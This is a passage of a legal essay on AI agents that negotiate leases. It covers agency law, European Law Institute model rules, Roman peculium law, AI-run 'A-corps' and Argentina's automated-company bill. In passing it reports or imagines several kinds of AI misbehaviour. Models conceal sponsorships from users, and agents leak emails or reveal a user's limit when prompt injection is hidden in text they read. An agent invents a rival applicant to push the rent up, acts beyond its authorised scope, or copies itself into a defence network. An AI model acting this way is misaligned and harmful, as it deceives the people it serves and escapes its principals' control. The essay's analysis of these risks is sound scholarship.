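A busy tenant may spend an hour on a lease renewal and skip half the clauses. An AI agent can read the whole lease, notice that it never defines "necessary works" and compare every flat advertised nearby. In "Algorithmic Consumers", a 2017 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren predicted that software would increasingly buy things for consumers, with less effort and fewer of the biases that sellers exploit. They also thought it could combine many consumers into one large buyer. If 40 tenants of the same property group used one agent, it might ask for a lower rent for all of them.

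Suppose again that the letting company would accept 1,000 a month, the tenant would pay at most 1,300, and the landlord's bargaining weight is 0.8. The tenant's agent could find a better alternative, which lowers that maximum, or it could bargain as skilfully as the landlord's side.

| What the tenant's agent does | Tenant's limit | Landlord's weight | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,300 | 0.8 | 1,240 |
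| Finds a better alternative | 1,200 | 0.8 | 1,160 |
| Matches the landlord's side in skill | 1,300 | 0.5 | 1,150 |
| Both | 1,200 | 0.5 | 1,100 |

An agent's skill alone saves the tenant 90 a month if they have no better alternative, but only 60 if they do. A skilled agent is therefore worth most to tenants without an alternative, but they still pay more than tenants who have one, and the agent can't find them a flat near the school if none exists.

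Gal and Elkin-Koren also warned that consumers who leave decisions to software give up some autonomy, and that a few large companies might control the software most people use. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, see a similar mix of benefits and risks. Buyers' agents could find price differences and switch between platforms, but an arms race for better agents would favour whoever has more computing power, data and skill. Both sides might also waste money trying to improve their bargaining positions. A tenant would probably lose an arms race against a property group and might never realise it, since people in Project Deal did not notice when they had the weaker agent.

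### Shadow principals

The agent's skill helps the tenant only if the agent uses it for the tenant. According to Lee's *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), developers are "shadow principals" who have persistent, extensive and hidden influence over agents that supposedly act for their users. That influence is incomplete because the user's instructions still matter.

In the lease example, the developer trained the model before the tenant used it and may change it at any time. The tenant can set a maximum rent but can't see why the agent gives up on the exit fee after one refusal. A human negotiator also has habits from their training, but the college that trained them cannot alter those habits halfway through a negotiation.

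Lee argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for reasoning about the developer's role, and that shadow principals undermine the law's goals. Lee proposes adapting the tools agency law already has. One rule that might be adapted requires an agent who serves several principals to get informed consent from all of them. The tenant could hardly give informed consent to influence they can't see, so developers would also need a duty to disclose that influence.

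Stocker and Lehr also count platforms and advertisers as possible shadow principals. Advertisers pay websites for human attention. If AI agents do the browsing, some of that money may go to AI developers instead, and advertisers could gain hidden influence over what agents recommend. For example, a property group might pay to have its flats appear first when tenants' agents search for homes. Users who build or adapt their own agents can resist this better than people who use a standard product, so the tenant is more exposed than the property group.

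Stocker and Lehr want to govern such agents with measurement systems that can detect misaligned agents and evaluate the bargains they make. For instance, a regulator could give the same lease renewal to several consumer agents and check whether they accept higher rents from landlords who advertise with the agents' developers. This test would be more informative than asking tenants whether they trust their agents.

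Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, object to treating an AI system as one agent acting for one principal. The company that trains a model sets its basic behaviour, the company hosting it decides how to run it, another developer adds instructions and tools, and the user types a request. The user may have no contract with most of these companies and cannot observe or change much of what they do. Agency law can handle long chains of human agents, but it treats each link as a relationship between a principal and an agent. With an AI agent, several companies shape the same decision at once.

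*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of that paper, gives the example of a customer who tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The AI serves the customer's wishes, but it is at best the airline's agent, and the customer is the third party. A tenant who uses a "personal renewal assistant" in the property group's app is in the same position, whatever the group calls the assistant.

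Some evidence suggests that divided loyalty affects what users get. Cheong and colleagues describe a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The models also concealed the sponsorship from users, and some promoted payday loans when instructed to. The test shows that a company can make an assistant work against its user without having it lie outright, but it did not measure how many companies do this.

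Cheong and colleagues would give each company in the supply chain its own duties, as American law does for investment advisers, brokers and custodians. For some kinds of harm, they suggest holding companies liable without proof of fault, or making a company disprove fault if it holds the evidence. They also want technical records of which company shaped which behaviour, and clearer information about what agents can't do.

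They do not want agents to be completely loyal to their users, because an agent that ignored its developer's safety rules could be dangerous. This qualifies the idea of shadow principals. If the developer prevents the tenant's agent from forging a payslip, it limits what the agent will do but doesn't side with the landlord. A solicitor would also refuse to forge one. The developer's influence weakens the tenant's claim to have a loyal negotiator when it serves the landlord or the developer's own profits at the tenant's expense.

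### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for legal reform, has written rules for consumers who make contracts through AI. Its fellows adopted the 25 articles on 15 April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules have no legal force unless legislators adopt them.

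The European Law Institute calls a consumer's AI agent a digital assistant and distinguishes two contracts. In the lease example, the tenant has one contract with the assistant's supplier and another, the lease, with the letting company. Under the basic approach set out in the *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, published in December 2023, whatever the assistant does counts as the consumer's own act, so if it accepts the renewal, the tenant has a lease. In return, the tenant must be able to stop a contract before it becomes binding, change the criteria the assistant uses and switch the assistant off. The institute stresses that attributing the assistant's acts to the consumer is not the same as treating software as an agent in the legal sense.

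The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the most important articles of the final version. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to a contract, or opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and warning users about problematic trading partners. For example, if the supplier knew that a landlord regularly billed tenants for new roofs, it might have to tell the tenant.

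Article 22 limits attribution when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations. This appears to protect consumers better than the interim report does. Under the interim report, even a decision nobody had anticipated would normally bind the consumer, who could then claim against the supplier for a faulty product.

Suppose the tenant asks for a one-year renewal and the assistant agrees to ten years. Under the interim report's approach, the tenant would be bound unless they had stopped the contract in time or could rely on a national rule about mistakes. Under Article 22, the tenant could probably get out of the contract, and the letting company would have to find somebody else. UNCITRAL's optional rule for automated contracts is narrower, because it protects the tenant only if the company knew, or should have known, that the tenant did not expect a ten-year term.

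Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned at the webinar whether this is fair to traders. She also thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too much and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission also warned against overly rigid obligations. Tang's concern about traders has some merit if the landlord is a retired teacher with one flat, but less if the landlord is a professional, who can ask the tenant to confirm an unusual term before relying on it.

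Article 22 would probably not help with the exit fee. An assistant that accepts a fee of four months' rent has bargained badly, but landlords do charge such fees, so the result is hardly outside reasonable expectations. The rules therefore protect the tenant better against an assistant that malfunctions than against one that bargains badly.

The European Law Institute's interim report left open what should happen if a consumer's assistant manipulates a trader. The reverse case matters more for a tenant who uses an agent. A landlord could hide instructions to the agent in the text of a web page, where no human would see them. The proposed Digital Fairness Act's ban on manipulative interfaces might cover this, but a court would first have to accept that manipulating a consumer's agent counts as manipulating the consumer.

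### Does the tenant remain a consumer?

In the interim report, the European Law Institute says that using a digital assistant should not affect whether someone counts as a consumer. It relies on *Costea*, in which a commercial lawyer could still be a consumer despite knowing a good deal about contracts. If legal training does not remove consumer protection, using a digital assistant probably shouldn't either.

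However, one of the project's leaders, Twigg-Flesner (2025), asks in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* whether the law should still assume that consumers are at an informational disadvantage. The question may become reasonable if good assistants are cheap and most people use them. For now, there are practical reasons to keep the assumption. If tenants lost their legal protection by installing an agent, those with the worst agents would be harmed most, because they would have neither good help nor legal protection. Landlords would also have a reason to offer every tenant a free agent, because installing it would end the tenant's protection.

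Treating the tenant as a consumer does not fully solve the problem, because the EU's test for unfair terms excludes individually negotiated ones. If the two AI agents exchange six drafts of the exit fee term, the letting company could accept that the tenant is a consumer but claim that the term was individually negotiated. The tenant could then lose the test's protection because their agent had bargained for them.

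A judge should consider whether the exchange could have changed the terms. If the letting company's agent had instructions never to accept a fee below four months' rent, six drafts are no better evidence of the tenant's influence than one. If the tenant's agent got the fee down to one month's rent, the company has a better argument, but the tenant has less reason to complain.

### The tenant's contract with the developer

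To get an agent, the tenant has to accept another company's standard terms. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability, rule out class actions and require arbitration, which replaces a court with a private hearing. It adds that most AI services don't face the outside discipline that licensed professions do.

Suppose the tenant pays 20 a month for the agent, and the terms cap the developer's liability at a year's payments, or 240. The agent overlooks the exit fee, and the tenant later has to pay 4,600 to leave. Even if the developer admits the mistake and pays the full 240, the tenant is 4,360 out of pocket. If the terms also rule out class actions, thousands of tenants with the same complaint would each have to bring a separate claim for 240, which few would think worth the trouble.

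In the EU, a tenant who uses the agent privately can challenge the developer's terms as unfair, because the tenant is a consumer in that contract too. The European Law Institute also regards a consumer assistant that makes unanticipated decisions as a defective product for which the supplier is liable. But the tenant would still have to find out what went wrong, and Cheong and colleagues point out that without internal logs, an outsider often can't tell carelessness from a deliberate trade-off.

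Standard contracts may divide risk more fairly. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* project builds on the 2025 rules and aims to produce terms for businesses to use and for consumer bodies and regulators to treat as a benchmark. But developers would have to choose to use them.

The letting company may have accepted a similar cap from its own developer, but it can cope more easily because it can spread the cost of an AI mistake over hundreds of leases, while the tenant has only one. A tenant who knows they would bear the loss may also be right to trust the agent with less, and so get less help from it.

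### Shutting agents out

A personal agent is also of little use if the other side refuses to deal with it. The leading case is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. Amazon claimed that Perplexity had sent its agent into customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised it as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has the same permission as the customer.

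The law firm William Fry reports that the appeals court cancelled Amazon's preliminary order against the agent because, on the evidence so far, the user who directed the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems. That helps consumers because it treats the agent as their tool. But the decision concerned only the preliminary order, so Amazon could still win with better evidence or a different legal argument. The ruling also does not require shops to make their websites work with agents.

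European law does not clearly settle whether a person with their own AI agent is still the weaker party. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that EU digital rules only partly cover AI agents, and that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, does not clearly categorise them.

Lawmakers could forbid businesses from blocking consumers' agents, but a complete ban on blocking would be hard to defend. A letting company may have good reason to exclude an agent that sends 10,000 messages a day or cannot prove whom it represents. But a company that uses AI to negotiate has a weak case for refusing to deal with a tenant's agent merely because it is AI.

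The letting company could require tenants to renew through its own portal and block other software there. The tenant's agent could then only advise the tenant, who would have to type every reply themselves. The agent could still explain the exit fee, but it could not reply as fast as the landlord's agent or keep several negotiations going at once. If the company later argued that the tenant's agent had made the two sides equal, a judge should give that argument little weight, because the company's power to exclude the agent is evidence that the tenant had little say over how they negotiated.

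### Two agents on the same model

Suppose the property group and the tenant both use agents that run on the same developer's model. The property group would still have some advantages besides its money. It can write detailed instructions, add software for planning each round and draw on the records of thousands of renewals, while the tenant probably types a few sentences into a standard app.

The company could also run 5,000 practice negotiations against the shared model to learn which offers the tenant's agent is likely to accept. The results would be imperfect because the tenant's actual instructions would differ, but the company could rarely learn as much about a human negotiator before talks begin. The tenant could try the same thing, but would learn much less without the landlord's instructions, minimum rent or past records. The tenant might therefore be better off with an agent that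 runs on a different developer's model, even a slightly less capable one.

A model shared by landlord and tenant is only partly comparable to a solicitor acting for both, who would have an obvious conflict of interest. Two copies of a model can run separately, and if the developer keeps the conversations apart, neither copy has access to what the other side has said. The shared model is then closer to a law book that both sides own. The conflict becomes real if the developer uses the tenant's messages to improve the landlord's service, or makes its consumer agents more willing to compromise because large landlords are better customers.

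The tenant's agent can also fail even if its developer is loyal to the tenant. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner presented the request as urgent. They explain that an agent processes all the text it receives in the same way and cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from anyone else's. If the landlord's agent could get the tenant's agent to reveal that the tenant would pay up to 1,300, the company could make just under 1,300 its final offer, when the tenant might have paid 1,240 without an agent.

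Changes by the developer can also harm the tenant. If the developer suspends the tenant's account on Thursday, the tenant has to negotiate without the agent before Friday's deadline. If it updates the model halfway through the talks, the agent may become more accommodating. The same update could affect the landlord's agent, but the letting company has staff who can take over, and it can usually wait until Monday.

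### When the tenant's agent should count

The letting company might argue that if its own agent's skill counts towards the landlord's strength, the tenant's agent should in fairness count towards the tenant's. That is reasonable, provided the judge looks at what each agent contributed to the negotiation and not merely at whether each side had one. For example, a landlord whose AI agent gave every tenant a discount would not look strong just because it had used an agent.

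To test the agent's loyalty, a judge would need to know who paid the developer, whether the developer disclosed any conflict of interest and whether the agent kept the tenant's limit secret. A developer's general influence is no reason to disregard the agent, since almost every consumer agent is influenced by its developer to some extent. But if the landlord had paid the developer to make the agent favour its offers, the agent's skill would count towards the landlord's bargaining power for that part of the negotiation. The tenant shouldn't have to prove a secret payment without help, because the landlord and the developer would hold the evidence.

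An agent's quality is easier to judge from the conversation than from its model's reputation. Cheong and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 leading agents in which reliability had not kept up with gains in accuracy over 18 months. An agent that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. They also report that AI negotiators routinely departed from limits their users had set. A tenant using one of the best models may therefore still have been badly represented. A judge could look at whether the agent noticed the exit fee, explained it correctly and asked for something better.

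The developer's power to withdraw or change the agent should matter only if it affected the talks. The tenant's position was weaker if the developer closed the account on Thursday, or if the tenant accepted the offer because their free trial was about to end. It was not weaker just because the developer could have closed the account, since human advisers can resign too.

Even a loyal and capable agent doesn't improve every part of a tenant's position. Under *Heller*, independent advice can make up for unequal bargaining power. A tenant whose own agent clearly explained the exit fee would find it hard to claim the fee was a surprise. But that explanation wouldn't help the tenant avoid the fee if the landlord refused to change it and there was no other flat near the school. In that case, a judge should count the explanation against the claim of surprise and still accept that the tenant had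 no real choice.

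## What changes if the AI has its own assets or legal identity?

So far the AI agent has owned nothing, so it could affect a negotiation only through the company it acts for. Some scholars and legislators want to give AI its own money or a company to run. The tenant in the lease example might then face a landlord that consists of software and a bank account, with a rich owner behind it. Roman lawyers dealt with a similar legal structure for centuries, though their agents were people.

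### Enslaved managers in Roman law

Enslaved people ran many of ancient Rome's shops, workshops and ships. They could not own property, sue or owe a debt that a court would enforce, yet they traded for masters who could be among the richest people in the empire. At first, a supplier who sold wine on credit to an enslaved shopkeeper had nobody to sue. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, then created several kinds of lawsuit that could be brought against the master. Gaius's *Institutes*, a textbook from about AD 160, and the *Digest*, issued by the emperor Justinian in 533, describe these lawsuits.

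A master often let an enslaved person manage a fund called the *peculium*, which could include cash, stock, land and even other enslaved people. The master still owned the fund and could take it back. But its accounts were separate from the master's, and the law counted debts between the master and the fund.

A master owed the whole debt if he had ordered the deal, or if he had appointed the enslaved person to manage a shop or ship and the deal was part of that job. Otherwise, he owed only what the fund contained plus any benefit he had received from the deal.

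Suppose an enslaved man called Stichus, a common name in the *Digest*'s examples, buys wine on credit for 15,000 sesterces and cannot pay. His fund holds 10,000, but he owes his master 2,000, which the master may deduct first.

| The master's part in the purchase | What the master owes the supplier |
|---|---|
| He ordered it, or appointed Stichus to run the wine shop | 15,000 |
| None, apart from letting Stichus have the fund | 8,000 |
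| None, but his household drank 3,000 worth of the wine | 11,000 |

The praetor also held a master liable for money he dishonestly took out of the fund. If the master knew that Stichus was trading with the fund and it could not cover the debts, the creditors could make him divide the trading stock in proportion to everyone's claims, without paying himself first. He was worse off in this respect than Aron Salomon, whose debentures put him ahead of his company's unsecured creditors.

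A master could restrict a manager's authority by putting up a notice. The jurist Ulpian thought it had to be written in clear letters, in a language local people could read, and posted in an obvious place by the shop. If rain had made it illegible, the master was liable.

In the lease example, the letting company put its AI agent in charge of renewals. By analogy with the Roman rule, the company would owe the tenant the full amount, even if it had given the agent a separate fund of 10,000. Although the Roman actions were about debts, the fact that mattered most in them, whether a wealthy person had put the negotiator in charge, would also help a judge of bargaining power work out whose resources were behind an offer. The size of the fund is less informative, because a rich master could keep it small.

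### Where the comparison fails

Roman slavery was a grave wrong. Masters could sell, beat and sexually abuse the people they enslaved, and courts normally accepted an enslaved person's testimony only under torture. The legal actions against the master protected creditors. Admiring the *peculium* as clever commercial design is misleading unless one adds that the law had first taken everything these people earned.

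The comparison with AI is also weak on the facts. Enslaved people were persons whose rights the law denied, whereas nobody has shown that current AI systems have experiences or interests that the law wrongly ignores. An enslaved manager could hope to buy his freedom with the fund, which gave him a strong reason to look after it. He also had one body and one memory, so a supplier knew whom he had dealt with. A company can run hundreds of copies of an AI agent, quickly change how they behave, and delete them soon afterward.

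The accounting idea is easier to apply to AI. The Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has suggested a "digital peculium", a fund that would cover a robot's obligations and limit what its owner has to pay. But the Roman rules suggest that this limit should not protect an owner who put the robot in charge of the business.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" that would have to pay for the damage they caused.

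More than 150 experts in fields including robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 opposing legal personhood for robots. Critics objected that it would shield manufacturers from liability. Suppose a robot with assets of 10,000 causes an injury that costs the victim 200,000. If only the robot is liable, the victim loses 190,000, and the manufacturer saves money because the robot is a legal person.

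The objection depends on how the law is written, since a legislature could make the robot liable in addition to its manufacturer. But then it is unclear what electronic personhood would add to compulsory insurance. The Parliament later abandoned the idea, and its 2020 resolution on liability for AI started from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

### Companies controlled by algorithms

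An AI would not need a new legal status if it could control an ordinary company. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that the statutes on limited liability companies (LLCs) may already allow this. Someone sets up an LLC as its only member, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves. If the company can continue without members, the program in effect controls its money and contracts. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this reading of the statutes.

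Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took the possibility seriously and wanted to prevent it. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), he predicted that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. They could hide that software controlled them and move to another jurisdiction if a government tried to regulate them.

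*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) seeks a position between Bayern and LoPucki. An AI would run an operating company with a narrow purpose, and a holding company controlled by humans would own that company and bear ultimate liability. Brensing, an independent researcher whose AGI Rights Project campaigns on the subject, is preparing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. The structure resembles the letting company and the property group, except that the parent accepts liability. If the tenant won 15,000 over the roof and the operating company had only 10,000, the holding company would owe the other 5,000.

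### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, makes the most detailed proposal: an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that AIs would run and humans would own. It could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its founders would have to disclose its owners, which many American states don't require for an LLC. A sale would take effect only once it was on a public record.

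An owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key. Whoever holds the key can act for the A-corp, and the manager can issue limited passes to other AIs. For example, one pass might let an AI spend up to $100, and another might let it read files but not sign anything. The other side would check each pass against a public registry, which should take less than a second.

If the pass is valid, the act counts as the A-corp's, and the company cannot defend itself by saying that a junior AI disobeyed its orders. If an AI tries to do something its pass does not cover, the check fails and the deal does not go through. This would be better for the tenant than agency law, under which someone who accepts a discount from a human negotiator may have to argue later about apparent authority. With an A-corp, the tenant could find out before signing whether the AI was authorized to offer the discount.

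Arbel and colleagues give two reasons for wanting A-corps. The first is to find the human behind an AI's actions. They imagine a person who asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can tell who was responsible for the decision. If each AI had needed an A-corp's pass, investigators could have traced the passes to a named owner.

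The second reason is to let the law influence AIs directly, because owners cannot foresee or monitor everything their AIs do. Arbel and colleagues argue that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be absurd if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable. They assume only that AIs pursue goals and need resources to reach them, especially computing power, not that AIs are conscious or afraid of punishment. When a court takes money from an A-corp, the AIs that run it can do less, so they have a reason to obey the law.

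They also expect each A-corp to develop consistent goals. Its manager would share the key only with AIs that want the same things, since an AI with other aims could spend all the money. A-corps whose managers chose badly would go broke.

This is a prediction, since A-corps do not exist yet. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, the essayist soniafpearson points out that whatever combination of model, code and context is running at the time makes the decision, but the A-corp pays the fine. The fine deters the AI only if the AI expects to be around later and to be worse off with less money. Liability also deters only up to the value of what a court can seize, as the economist Steven Shavell showed, so an A-corp with 10,000 has as much to lose from a judgment for 10,000 as from one for 10 million.

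### Limited liability by default

Arbel and colleagues would give the owners of A-corps limited liability, as company law does for ordinary shareholders. One reason is that owners could still lose their stake, and a court could still hold them personally liable if they ordered the wrongdoing, were negligent in building the AI, mixed their money with the A-corp's or gave it too little capital. Where no human could realistically have prevented the harm, making the owner pay would not prevent similar harm in future. The other reason is that people would be more willing to put their AIs into registered companies if doing so protected their savings.

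They are not firmly committed to this default. If it leaves too many victims unpaid, they suggest wider veil-piercing, stricter liability for employers and, as a last resort, A-corps with unlimited liability. They also want courts to develop the rules on human responsibility "aggressively", because AI is opaque and new companies are easy to set up. That would be a change from cases like *Walkovszky*, in which underfunding the company was not enough to make its owner liable.

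Under Roman law, an A-corp's owner would probably have been liable for all its debts by default, because the owner appoints the AI manager by handing over the key, and a Roman master who appointed a shop's manager had to pay the shop's debts in full. An A-corp owner would instead be in roughly the position of a master who had only provided a fund and was liable only up to its value. The owner might even do better, because a Roman creditor could also recover any benefit the master got from the deal, while shareholders normally keep dividends the company lawfully paid them.

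Limited liability has encouraged people to start businesses they would otherwise have avoided, which is a good modern reason for the difference. But that reason is weaker when the owner is rich and the creditor is a tenant who could not have asked for a guarantee. A legislature could require insurance or minimum capital. soniafpearson warns that a very high requirement would push activity into less regulated places, as an 80% capital requirement for banks would push lending elsewhere.

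### Would A-corps put AIs in control of the economy?

If A-corps succeed, they will accumulate wealth, and AIs might end up controlling much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less harm than taxes on human work, since AIs may have no use for leisure. People would also keep the vote, so they could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

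The comparison with a few dominant AI companies is fair, but A-corps would not necessarily spread wealth more widely, because their human owners could be shareholders in those same companies. Governments can already tax ordinary companies, so taxation is not a special advantage of A-corps, although a public record of owners would make evasion harder. The argument about voting assumes that voters can still control a government when A-corps and their owners hold much of the country's wealth.

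### Argentina's automated companies

In May 2026, Argentina's President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to create the "automated company", according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Such a company would pursue its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no employees for its ordinary operations. It would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name, as Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* explains. A tenant renting from one would know from its name that software ran the company, but not who owned it.

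Milei promoted the idea as "non-human corporations", and soniafpearson describes it as letting AI agents own their own companies. The bill is more cautious. According to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, an automated company would need a human administrator and would be liable for damage its AI caused. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would still have to supervise the outcome. Historian Yuval Noah Harari nevertheless warned that giving AI too much power could make companies less accountable. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, thinks automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. Arbel told CNA that the bill could usefully give AI agents a digital ID, which is also a central part of the A-corp proposal.

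Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported that the bill stalled and that a Senate committee took it up again in August. Later that month the government announced changes in response to criticism. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), every automated company would have to have a natural or legal person responsible for it, and its administration would have to include at least a legal person capable of controlling the automated systems. If the final text allows a legal person to take this role alone, the responsible "person" could be another company, and a property group could supervise its automated landlord through a subsidiary with no money.

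The bill had apparently not become law by late November. Electoral reform and a gambling law dominated the Senate's last ordinary session of the year, according to Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* and Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026).

### American bans on AI personhood

Some American states have enacted laws that deny legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also deny it to animals and features of the natural environment. Legislators in other states have proposed similar bans, such as Ohio's House Bill 469.

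These laws would not clearly prevent a state from creating A-corps, because the legal person would be the company and the AI would only run it. Rules on who may manage a company are probably a bigger obstacle. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. Wyoming and Tennessee have been more open to the idea. Both recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members govern through software, and Arbel and colleagues consider the A-corp a modest step beyond them.

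### An A-corp as the tenant's landlord

Suppose an A-corp replaces the letting company in the lease example. It has 10,000 in cash, rents the flat from the property group and lets it to the tenant. An A-corp needs a human owner, so the property group's founder owns all the A-corp's shares.

Unlike an ordinary AI agent, the A-corp has its own disagreement point. If the tenant leaves, the A-corp has an empty flat, still owes rent to the property group and has less money for computing. A judge can therefore assess the A-corp's own bargaining position.

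That position depends on the founder. Suppose the tenant would still pay at most 1,300 a month. On its own, the A-corp can't afford an empty month and would accept 900. If the founder promises to cover the loss, the A-corp can hold out for at least 1,000, the same minimum the letting company had.

| The founder's help | Lowest rent the A-corp would accept | Landlord's weight | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
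| None | 900 | 0.5 | 1,100 |
| Covers the cost of an empty flat | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,150 |
| Also lets the A-corp wait as long as it likes | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1,240 |

The founder's help costs the tenant up to 140 a month, even though the A-corp has the same 10,000 in every row. A judge who looked only at the A-corp's accounts could not tell a struggling landlord from one able to wait for years.

The founder can also keep the A-corp small. Whenever its balance rises above 10,000, the property group could raise the A-corp's rent, or the founder could take a dividend. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take all the assets and wind the company up. In this way, an A-corp's money is rather like the *peculium*, which looked like the manager's own money but could be taken back by the master.

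A strong owner could go further and put each of a thousand flats into a separate A-corp. Each tenant would appear to be dealing with a tiny landlord, although the same AI ran all thousand flats and learned from every negotiation. Arbel and colleagues think registration fees and the need for capital would discourage people from creating so many A-corps, and they point out that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But owners may split a business to limit their liability even when splitting it is inconvenient, and sharing one AI would make the split cheaper.

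The public record of owners would help a judge find the founder behind all these companies, but it might not help the tenant before signing. Under the proposal, an AI's pass identifies the A-corp but normally doesn't have to reveal the human principal to the other side. This protects privacy, but it leaves the tenant unable to tell whether the landlord could easily do without them. A legislature could require any A-corp that rents out homes to disclose its owners, and their other A-corps, at the start of a negotiation.

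Most of the rules that protect weaker parties would apply to the A-corp much as they would to the letting company. A judge comparing actual strength would still have to ask what the founder contributed to the negotiation, but the A-corp's digital records might make this easier to establish than for an ordinary subsidiary.

The founder could also try to benefit from the A-corp's small size. Suppose the A-corp signs a harsh contract with a roofing firm and then asks a court to set it aside because it is a small company with 10,000. As with the bakery that a food company mostly owned, the court's decision would depend on whether the founder had helped with the negotiation.

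### When the tenant has an A-corp too

Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that take significant actions in public to use an A-corp, even when they work for a private person. The tenant's assistant would then have to negotiate through one. If the A-corp signed the lease in its own name, the tenant might lose the protection of EU consumer law, since only natural persons can be consumers. A tenant who followed the rules on AI agents would then be worse off than one who negotiated without an agent.

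The tenant could avoid this by having the A-corp sign the lease as their agent and name them in it. The tenant would then be the party to the contract and remain a consumer. But if the A-corp's pass hid the tenant's name, the landlord would be dealing with an unidentified principal, and under American agency law the A-corp could become a party as well. A legislature that made A-corps compulsory would therefore need to state that a person who rents a home through one is still a consumer.

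## What if the AI's aims differ from those of the company behind it?

A judge who counts an AI agent's skill as part of a company's strength assumes that the agent used that skill for the company. This is usually a safe assumption, but as Arbel and colleagues point out, an AI's objectives come from its training, its instructions, its users' requests and its stored memories, and nobody fully controls how these combine. The letting company's agent might ignore an instruction or serve somebody else. An AI might also have to negotiate with the company that built it.

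### When the agent exceeds its authority

In 2026, AI laboratories' agents acted outside their authorised scope, and OpenAI described one such case in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An AI letting agent could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose the letting company forbids its agent to mention other applicants, but the agent tells a tenant that somebody has offered 1,200 a month for the flat. The tenant then agrees to match that offer instead of paying 1,150.

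A human negotiator who pursued aims that differed from the company's would breach a duty to it. The Restatement rules reproduced in Open Casebook require agents to stay within their actual authority and obey lawful instructions. The company could sue the negotiator for its losses. It can't sue the AI agent, so any claim would have to be against the developer, under the licence.

The company might prefer to disown the agent. Under a model jury instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, jurors are to find for the principal if the agent acted outside the scope of its authority. The doctrine of apparent authority keeps companies from using secret instructions to escape responsibility. In California, it covers authority that a company carelessly lets people believe the agent has, according to Justia's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)*.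 A claimant can also rely on the company's approval of similar earlier acts, as Justia's *CACI No. 3709. Ostensible Agent* explains. If the letting company had honoured 30 unauthorised discounts, it would have trouble rejecting the next one.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Suppose that on Monday the company withdraws its agent's permission to offer discounts but leaves the agent running on its website. If the agent were human, a tenant who accepted a discount on Wednesday without knowing about the change could probably keep it, and the tenant should be no worse off because the agent is software.

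A company can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, the company must consciously decide to approve the act, knowing all the relevant facts. The act then counts as if the company had authorised it from the start. In California, the claimant must prove, among other things, that the company learned the material facts and then approved the conduct, according to FormsWorkflow's *3710. Ratification*.

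That requirement suits a manager who hears about one strange deal better than it suits a company that collects rent on 500 leases negotiated by AI, where nobody reads the conversations. The company profits from the invented applicant but has not knowingly approved the lie. If the tenant complains, and the company reads the conversation and still insists on 1,200, it has arguably ratified what the agent did.

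California's code also has rules on accepting benefits and on partial ratification, which Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* lists. A principal that ratifies part of an indivisible transaction ratifies all of it, so the letting company couldn't keep a lease and reject the repair promise that persuaded the tenant to sign.

If the tenant sues over the lie itself, a comparable rule is that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement, an employee leaves that scope only through an independent course of conduct not intended to serve any purpose of the employer. An employee who lies to get a higher rent breaks the rules but still serves the employer.

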